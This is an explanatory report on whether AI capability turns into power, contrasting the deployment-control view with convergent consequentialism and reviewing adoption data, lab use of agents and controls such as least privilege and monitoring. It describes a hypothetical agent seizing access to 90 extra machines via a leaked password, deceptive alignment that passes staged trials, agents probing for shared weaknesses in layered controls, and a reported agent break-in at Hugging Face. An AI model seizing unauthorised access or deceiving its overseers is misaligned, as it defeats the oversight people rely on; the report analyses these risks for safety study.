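# Deployment Control and Convergent Consequentialism: Two Accounts of How AI Capability Becomes Power

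## The question and the two answers

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and its power is how much it can change the world around it. Researchers who study AI risk disagree about how far greater capability leads to greater power. On one view, people decide what an AI system is allowed to affect, so a more capable system gains power only as fast as people grant it. On the other, a system that is good enough at solving hard problems will also seek resources and ways around restrictions, because these help with nearly any hard problem, and it will gain power that nobody meant it to have.

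Much of AI policy depends on the answer. If people's decisions limit how much power AI has, companies and regulators can let models improve and focus on permissions, monitoring and rules for use. If models gain power as they become more capable, those measures weaken as the models improve, and companies and regulators have to focus on the models themselves or on not building them.

### Capability, power and coupling

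Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. The same model does more with better tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a database can supply facts that a model's training left out, and an outside service can carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as potential whose consequences depend on the organisations, markets and governance around it.

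Power has two definitions in this debate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define it as "the ability to modify one's environment" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They want the word to replace "intelligence", which they find too vague to reason with. They argue that modern humans differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools.

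Philosophers who write about AI takeover tend to use Joe Carlsmith's 2021 definition of power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) adopts it, taking power to be roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". His standard example is money, and he also cites general-purpose technology.

Software that opens the gates of a dam has a great deal of power by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition but rather little by Carlsmith's, since releasing a flood serves few objectives. Carlsmith defines power as useful for most objectives, so his definition already implies that almost any system with an objective has some reason to acquire it. Bales relies on this implication when he sketches why AI systems might seek power. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition doesn't settle whether they have such a reason. Power can be defined broadly enough for both debates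 as the ability to change one's environment, including through resources, access and influence over people.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear about advanced AI in two steps: rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to people losing control of them. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, so they see two places to intervene. The first is to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power through control, which means measures outside the model that restrict what it can do, whatever its aims. Examples include limited permissions, monitoring, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments where a program can run without reaching anything else. The second is to stop power from leading to harm through alignment, which means changing the model itself so that it aims at what its developers intend. Narayanan and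 Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) have mostly given up on limiting power and put their hopes in alignment, whereas they themselves put their hopes in limiting power rather than in alignment.

The two camps disagree about the link from capability to power. In this report, "coupling" means how strongly an AI system's power rises when its capability rises.

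Writers use "loss of control" loosely. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions often fail to define control. They define it broadly as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control through mere disruption, without any AI system gaining it. The argument about coupling concerns the narrower and more common sense, in which people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Even in this sense, a gain for the system is not automatically a loss for humanity. Bales argues that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely large amounts of power, and he calls the case for expecting such gains speculative.

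### The deployment control account

Narayanan and Kapoor are the leading proponents of the deployment control account, the view that deployment practice and the speed of adoption determine how much power capable AI has. Their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), describes a long causal chain between a gain in capability and any effect on society. Benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys a system, and each link in the chain gives people a chance to intervene. They think that diffusion, the spread of a technology through organisations and society, takes decades, and that organisations involve a system in consequential decisions only after it has done well at less critical ones. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own technical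 design.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are stating a worldview, that they describe the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it, and that they leave out military AI. They also decline to look beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's but still short of superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as people usually frame it. Many readers apparently find the thesis close to a tautology, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it a very weak claim. It is surely weak when applied to ordinary office software, but it becomes strong when the system is good at breaking into computers, because the outside limits then have to hold against the system's own efforts to get past them. They write that the limits "are (and should be) external", which is both a forecast and a recommendation, and the forecast depends partly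 on people following the recommendation.

### Convergent consequentialism

The rival account is older. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as their own survival, because these raise the chance of reaching almost any goal. He called this instrumental convergence and credited two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro as the pioneering work. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a more intelligent system is better at finding ways to reach any outcome. The step from capability to power will seem much less natural to someone who thinks of capability as a list of tasks, such as translating a contract or reading an X-ray.

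The best-known proponents of convergent consequentialism today are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In written conversations moderated by Soares in September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued over whether an AI system could become extremely good at science without also becoming good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky described the dangerous kind of thinking as a search for an action whose predicted result gets a high score. Such thinking is usually called consequentialist, in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines it as doing one thing because one predicts that a preferred outcome will follow. "Convergent" refers to the claim that sufficiently capable systems tend to arrive at such thinking however people build them. Yudkowsky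 complained that people keep devising slightly new forms of it and then denying that it is the same thing, much as inventors keep proposing new perpetual motion machines. Ngo was not persuaded. He thought it plausible that an AI system could understand the world much better than people do while being far less inclined to pursue goals in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They write in *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, that AI systems able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to "want" things. They mean that such a system will reliably steer towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change,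 not that it will have feelings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise describes power-seeking in terms of behaviour, as a tendency to keep options open and acquire resources whatever the goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what counts as "sufficiently impressive". On another page of the same supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they write that they think curing ageing would take a dogged, strategic, goal-oriented system, but they are less sure about curing cancer. Rohin Shah's summary of the 2021 conversations in Alignment Newsletter (2022) likewise ties Yudkowsky's argument to plans with enormous effects on the world. The account therefore implies that systems able to solve harder problems will be more driven, but it gives no threshold, so a well-behaved system doing modest work is only weak evidence against it.

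"Convergent consequentialism" is not a settled name. Krueger, in *Let's talk about convergent rationality*, discussed a neighbouring idea as the "convergent rationality thesis". The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* links wanting to the ability to complete long tasks. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant believed a "Convergent Consequentialist Cognition Thesis" but granted that nobody had yet proved the strong version. Some people take the argument seriously but don't accept its conclusion. Bales, for example, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the argument's steps and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

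### Ten machines out of a thousand

A simple sum helps to show where the accounts part. Neither camp uses it; it is a bookkeeping device and no more than that. Granted access is the permissions, credentials, money or roles that people knowingly give a system. Seized access is any reach that the system obtains beyond what people gave it. Then:

power = granted access + seized access

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines and uses an AI agent to maintain them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person choosing each step. The company gives the agent credentials (passwords or digital keys) for 10 of the machines. The agent's granted access is 10, its seized access is 0, and its power is 10. The company then replaces the agent with a successor that is twice as capable, meaning it completes twice as many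 of the company's test tasks.

On the deployment control account, the system's power stays at 10 machines. A higher test score does not change which passwords the other 990 machines accept, and the company has good commercial reasons to restrict a new system's access. After six months of reliable work, the company might extend the system's credentials to 40 machines. Its power would then be 40. Capability would have contributed to the increase, but a manager would have had to approve it and could still reverse it.

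On Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the answer depends on the job. If the agent only installs updates on its own 10 machines, further access would gain it nothing, and the successor may well stay within them. If the job is harder, such as keeping a service running when faults begin on machines outside its reach, access to those machines would help, and a system good at finding routes to an outcome can find that one too. Suppose an administrator once left a password to 90 other machines in a log file. The old agent read the file but didn't see how the password could help. The successor does, and uses it. Granted access is still 10, seized access is 90 and power is 100, so a doubling of capability has multiplied power by ten. The successor needs no malice towards the company to do this. Power also jumps when the agent becomes good enough to exploit an opening that already existed, so a clean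 record with earlier agents would have given the company little warning.

To tell the two accounts apart, an observer needs to know how the 90 extra machines were added, and can learn almost nothing from the total alone. A company could hand them over for convenience, and those who take AI takeover seriously expect a good deal of this. According to Bales, one reason they think a bid for more power could succeed is the power that people will already have handed to AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes nearly the same distinction, between operators who expand a system's role and deployments that allow the system to obtain further resources. It also warns that restrictions at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence about later boundaries. Resources obtained by deception count as seized, because an administrator whom an agent has tricked into typing a password did not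 knowingly give it that access.

The sum is flawed because it counts every machine equally, although one that issues passwords to the rest matters more than hundreds of the others. It also leaves out how well an agent uses the machines it can access. A better agent can do more with the same 10 machines, which is an increase in power by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. The sum therefore measures reach, where most of the disagreement lies, but understates coupling because it misses gains from skill.

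### The steps from capability to power

Between a more capable model and a more powerful one lie several steps, and the accounts disagree at nearly all of them.

1. People give the system access. How much, and how soon, depends on adoption and on who grants permission.
2. Controls around the model keep it within that access, or fail to.
3. The problem is hard enough that extra resources, or a way around a restriction, would help to solve it.
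4. Training has produced a model that pursues outcomes and will act on such an opportunity. Much turns here on reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's behaviour and, as Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes it, strengthens or weakens the patterns of thinking that led to it.
5. The system is skilled enough to succeed against the people and the defences in its way.

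Granted access needs only people's consent, while seized access needs a control to fail, a reason for the model to go further, a disposition to act on that reason and the skill to succeed. Anyone who is confident that one of these conditions won't be met can expect seized access to stay near zero. But the conditions are not independent, because the skill that makes a system worth deploying on a hard problem may also let it defeat the controls. Incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, are relevant to several of these conditions at once.

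## How adoption and permission limit what AI systems are given

According to the deployment control account, people extend an AI system's granted access slowly, because developers have to turn a better model into a product, users have to learn what it is good for, and organisations have to change how they work before they trust it with much. Capability could therefore rise quickly for years while granted access grew only as fast as organisations changed their routines and legislatures passed laws.

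### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their stages from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new technologies spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion may require new laws and new structures within firms. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation and list the speed limits at each stage.

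| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps people at work | Unreliability; the last stretch from a capable model to a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
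| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation; laws and norms |

The argument depends least on invention. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research is advancing as fast as the growing number of papers suggests, but they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Innovation takes longer because a model that can usually do a task may still fail too often for anyone to sell it for that purpose, a problem called the capability-reliability gap. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and leaves out much of what lawyers do for their clients.

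The harm errors can do makes the gap harder to close. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. It could learn this quickly because a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which yields data for improving the software further. This loop took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. In other industries much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the process for every sector and sometimes for every organisation.

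*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes the lesson from cars. The group, which forecasts much faster change, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that today's systems learn slowly because they need too much data, a weakness that may shrink as AI improves. This is a reasonable objection to a fixed speed limit on innovation, but it has less force against the later stages, since even a teenager who learns in twenty hours must pass a test before driving alone.

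The later stages depend on people and institutions. Users need time to change their habits and to learn what can go wrong. Regulators set conditions in the riskiest areas, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Organisations change even more slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors in buildings designed for steam, and the large gains came only after they redesigned the buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology,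 although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone.

Each stage also brings a different amount of access. Suppose a laboratory trains a model to diagnose illness from scans. The model has no access to any hospital yet. Once a vendor builds a product around it, it receives the scans that customers send. When a doctor adopts the product and considers its suggestions, it gains some influence over treatment. It can order treatment itself only after a hospital has reorganised its work and regulators have agreed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these last steps, which give the system the most power, to take longest.

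### What the adoption data show

Narayanan and Kapoor's oldest evidence concerns predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or what will happen to them. For an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, they compiled about 50 applications, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these used decades-old statistical techniques, chiefly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models. They see safety as a major reason, because developers find it hard to test a complex model for every situation it might encounter.

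The list shows that agencies didn't use newer methods for these decisions, but it doesn't show why. Perhaps they were being careful, or perhaps they had no reason to switch because a newer method adds little when the data consist of a few variables per person.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the danger is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of the model's variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the developers had in effect given the model part of the answer during testing. The case explains why a careful hospital would hesitate over the next such product. But it also counts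 against the claim that systems must be shown to work before organisations rely on them, because hospitals used this one with a serious flaw that earlier tests had missed.

Outside such high-stakes settings, Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from surveys. One found that 40% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. But most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a PC cost far more to try than a chatbot, so they think generative AI may have been adopted more slowly than PCs once intensity of use is taken into account.

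In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and most of them may ignore it. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, for example, work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day.

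Several surveys suggested that use at work had stalled by late 2025. According to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues found that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found that the share of Americans using it at work fell from 46% to 37% over the summer of 2025.

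Growth has since picked up, at least in the official figures for firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports Census Bureau data showing that 22% of US businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points from the start of the year. Surveyed firms expected a further rise of three points over the next six months. The Census definition of AI includes machine learning and voice recognition, which businesses have used for a decade or more. Among the firms that used AI in February, about half did not appear to use it for any specific task, and only 2% of employers had cut jobs because of it.

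Other surveys report far higher adoption but similarly shallow use. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article from a Japanese technology site, covers a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey found that 69% of the firms used some form of AI. The executives used it for an average of about an hour and a half a week, and around nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

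Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses in August 2026, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI. These owners had chosen to take a business course and are probably keener than most, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), on the same survey, reports that 86% of the users relied on standalone chatbots and 18% used agents.

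The share of organisations using agents is more informative about AI systems' power than the overall adoption rate. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a brochure gives it no access beyond the conversation, whereas an agent usually needs files, accounts or credentials to be useful. The surveys therefore support the claim that most organisations have given AI systems little access so far, but they offer less support for the idea that careful decisions keep access limited. About 74% of the small-business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it, so whichever employee first connects a tool may decide much of the access it gets.

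Programming is the large exception to slow adoption. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, but a rise of that size is hard to reconcile with slow adoption everywhere.

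Narayanan accepts that AI now writes most code. In a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, he argued that writing code is only about a third of a software engineer's job. Another third is deciding what to build, and the rest is delivering it, which includes checking the code, fitting it into a customer's systems and being accountable when it fails. He said that AI had reduced the time spent writing code and that the other two parts had, if anything, expanded to fill it. Mounk wondered whether companies built around AI from the start might do without much of that human judgement. Employment figures can't show how much power AI systems have been given, because a firm can keep all its engineers and still give its AI agents much wider access to its code.

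### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but it expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI spreads. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which began praising Hitler after an untested update to the social media platform X. xAI briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept consulting it.

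They also argue that language models bypass institutions altogether. A hospital has to buy and install a sepsis predictor and train staff to use it, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such statistics by asking what professionals use the tools for. They point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is too large to be explained by enthusiasm for the technology, and the two surveys probably asked about different things. In both cases, the chatbot gains some influence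 over what the doctor thinks, but the doctor can ignore it and still writes the prescription.

The AI Futures Project argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. Its example is the tariffs the US government announced in April 2025, whose formula could have come from a single chatbot session. Several news outlets suggested that officials might have taken the formula from a chatbot, because popular models produced the same one. The government denied it, and nobody has established what happened. The criticism of the work-hours figure is fair even if the tariff story is false.

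The objection is strongest when the concern is loss of control, because the most permissive adopter then matters much more than the average one. Suppose 100 companies each run 1,000 machines. Ninety-nine give their AI agents access to 10 machines, and one gives its agent access to 900. A survey would show cautious adoption almost everywhere, with an average of about 19 machines per company. That would be roughly right for judging productivity across the economy, but one agent would already control 900 machines, and the other companies' caution would do nothing to restrain it.

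In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets and regulators punish reckless adopters, and they give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo expanded cautiously and came to lead the industry on safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence to operate and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the poor safety records helped cause these commercial failures.

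The mechanism depends on other people being able to see the harm and trace it to a company, as they can with a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this was not the case with social media, where researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms did to society and regulators were slow to act. The access a company gives AI agents on its own premises is even harder for outsiders to see.

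The adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's forecast are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Its evidence on the last two is thin. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Neither figure shows what the systems are permitted to access or control, and the AI Futures Project says it doesn't know all the details of military use. Since Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, neither side has much evidence on whether armed forces adopt AI slowly. Far more information is available about the laboratories.

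### Agents inside the laboratories

AI laboratories have unusually strong reasons to adopt their own products early. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list several: AI research is mostly digital work with many clear measures of success, automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and the companies have more data on their own working methods than anyone else. Hardly any of the obstacles in Narayanan's table apply, because the developers are also the users, already understand the product, and can put a new model to work without waiting for a customer to approve it.

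Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company used a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, at which the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated under closer human direction. Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any area it measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

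All these figures are Anthropic's own, and the company derived the index from internal records such as messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026). An earlier review by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gives some reason for caution. METR examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 and found that the company's internal survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the company framed the questions. METR did not review the new index, but the index also depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own work. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research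 and development*, the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees, which would allow them to check that judgement.

The direction of change is easier to believe than the exact percentage, because other laboratories describe something similar. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses agents that can run code to train, evaluate and secure future models, and Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. These are also companies' statements about themselves, and some of the people who wrote the paper work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, even if Anthropic's true figure were half of what it published, the share would have gone from almost nothing to about an eighth in half a year. The Census figure for US businesses, which counts any use of AI, rose by four points over a slightly longer period. The change the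 laboratories describe does not look like a transition that takes decades.

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. This fits Narayanan's sandwich well, since people spend their time checking what AI systems have written. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, based on two case studies, whose title states that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

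A bottleneck in review shows that people still decide what goes into the code, but a company whose agents write code faster than its staff can read it will be tempted to let some through unread. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay foresees this "ever-present temptation" and expects the added safety risk to act as a natural check on giving up too much control. That check may well work for a company that sells software to hospitals and would lose them after a serious failure. It looks weaker for a laboratory in a close race, where speed is rewarded soon and outsiders may never learn of the risks taken. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their newest systems internally first, where substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

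The access at stake is also unusual. An agent that helps to build the next model can affect every later deployment of that model, while one that maintains a retailer's website can affect only the website. Chan and colleagues fear that a misaligned system could "poison" its successors in this way. A laboratory also owns some of the largest collections of computers in the world. Anthropic's figures of 26% and 30,000 measure how much work Claude does and how many agents are running, so they don't show how much of this any one agent can reach. But agents can hardly do research and engineering at that scale without permission to run code on the company's machines.

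Even a system that improved itself would need customers, licences and physical experiments, so the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would still apply outside the laboratory. Anthropic makes a similar concession, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the company's view, self-improving AI still couldn't speed up learning what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election date set by a constitution. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to overcome some of these bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Slow adoption offers no protection against this form of seized access, because the system would not wait for anyone to adopt it. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive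 self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

Slow diffusion therefore limits what AI systems are given across most of the economy, but not inside the laboratories that build them. Programming falls somewhere between the two, and the position of governments and armed forces is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept either their economic case or their safety case alone. The adoption data bear mainly on the economic case. Within a laboratory, managers can still refuse an agent a credential or shut it down, and Anthropic says an automated monitor checks every action its agents take on the platform. The safety case has to rest on controls like these, because laboratories use the most capable systems first and in the largest numbers.

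## How controls around a model are meant to hold

The deployment control account relies on controls around the model to keep seized access near zero, an idea older than today's language models. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) recounts Bostrom's distinction between capability control, which limits what a superintelligent system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it goals that serve people. One form of capability control is "boxing", which confines the system physically or restricts the information that passes in and out.

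In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to have to keep a "galaxy brain" in a box, a prospect they agree is terrifying. They think AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. They also doubt that AI will become superhumanly good at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about both, control is much more tractable, and engineers can adapt methods they already use to prevent accidents and computer break-ins.

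### Five kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of control concentrate on two extremes, in which either developers align the model and then leave safety decisions to it, or a person approves every action it takes. Approving every action wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer starts to approve things without looking, or a less careful competitor takes the business. A model left to make safety decisions often lacks the information to determine whether an action is harmful. For example, when it writes a persuasive email, it lacks the information to determine whether the sender is running a marketing campaign or trying to steal passwords. The developers could give it access to the sender's private data, but that would create a new security risk.

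Most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fall between these extremes. The company from the earlier example, with 1,000 machines and an agent that holds credentials for 10 of them, could apply at least five of these controls.

*Least privilege* is the computer security rule that people and programs should have only the access their tasks require. The company follows it by giving the agent credentials only for the 10 machines it maintains.

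*Auditing* means assessing how well the system does what it is supposed to do, before deployment and periodically afterwards. The company might run the agent on copies of its machines and check everything it changed.

*Monitoring* happens while the system runs. Software compares the agent's behaviour with what the company expects and alerts a person when the two differ, for example when the agent tries to log in to a machine it has never maintained.

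A *fail-safe* puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. If an update fails halfway, the machine might restore the last working version and wait for an engineer.

A *circuit breaker* stops operations automatically once some measure crosses a preset limit, such as five restarts in an hour. Regulators introduced new ones for financial markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in which automated trading probably played a part.

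These measures all act on the model's access or behaviour, so they don't depend on its having good intentions. A program without the password can't get in, whether it is hostile or confused. The company can therefore use the controls without knowing the model's goals, and the controls also protect the company against ordinary bugs.

Least privilege works only if someone has set the permissions correctly, and a stray password in a log file can defeat it. Monitoring needs an accurate record and a person who responds in time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that people often confuse control with oversight, and it reserves "control" for measures that act in advance or in real time. By that definition, an audit that discovers last month's break-in does not count as control, though it may help prevent the next one.

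Narayanan and Kapoor want several controls at once, because any one of them can fail. Security engineers call this defence in depth. It works better when the controls fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of three controls would miss one unauthorised login in ten. If their failures are independent, only one login in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on the same faulty log and miss the same logins, one in ten does. A capable agent that wants to get through may look for a shared weakness like this, whereas an accident would hit it only by chance. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that pursues outcomes to search in this way, since it still has a reason to try the next route after one is closed.

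### Trust in stages

Controls limit what a system can reach at a given moment. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about how its access should grow, in reply to a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells an extremely capable AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system takes the instruction literally and seizes the world's resources, including those people need to survive.

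Narayanan and Kapoor ask how such a system would ever have got so far. They imagine a robot that someone sends to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Nobody would put it in charge of a factory. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably where less is at stake.
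2. A system that would behave badly with a lot of access will also behave badly with a little, and people will notice.
3. When people notice, they stop the system or repair it.
4. Until then, the controls keep the system within the little access it has.

Organizations extend trust to an AI system gradually, so people catch a badly behaved system while it can still do only minor damage. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this gradual extension of trust as "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology."

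The argument works well for faults that occur at a steady rate, because a company can make the trial longer to catch them. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one task out of every 1,000. A trial of 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, but extending it to 3,000 tasks raises the chance to about 95%.

It works less well for faults that appear only in new circumstances. "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, began to talk strangely during long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Even a million short test conversations would not have exposed the problem. The second premise failed here without any deception. A chatbot that talks strangely does little harm, so the case also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that many failures will be discovered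 without much damage. But it is a reason not to treat a clean record in small tasks as strong evidence about large ones.

### What if the system is pretending?

Deception threatens the second premise more seriously. A system might behave well during testing and early deployment, then turn harmful once it had enough power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. A company could not detect this danger through early trials, however long they lasted, because the system would never behave badly at low stakes.

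Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", which developers should work on before release and throughout deployment. They point out that tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluations, and that better AI helps people detect deception as well as helping models deceive. Defenders can also examine the model's internals. If a deceptive model passes these checks anyway, many of the defences lie outside it and don't depend on anyone having detected the deception.

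The last point is the strongest, because a password is no weaker when the agent it blocks is lying about its aims. But a company runs trials to decide when to relax its restrictions. If a deceptive system passes every stage, the company will eventually give it the credentials for all 1,000 machines, and least privilege will then permit everything it needs.

Looking inside the model would help a company avoid that mistake, though Narayanan and Kapoor say how much it helps depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They give no reason to think detection will improve faster than deception. Calling deception an engineering problem expresses confidence that people can solve it. Engineers do solve many hard problems, but the systems they work on don't usually adapt to their tests.

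Good controls can also make trials less informative. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI system would rationally attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Controls lower that chance, so they can deter attempts as well as block them. But the more they deter, the less a company learns from its agent's good behaviour, because an agent that doesn't want to exceed its bounds looks the same as one that stays within them because it expects to fail. The two may behave very differently once the company relaxes its controls or replaces the agent with a more skilled successor.

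### Control as an unsolved problem

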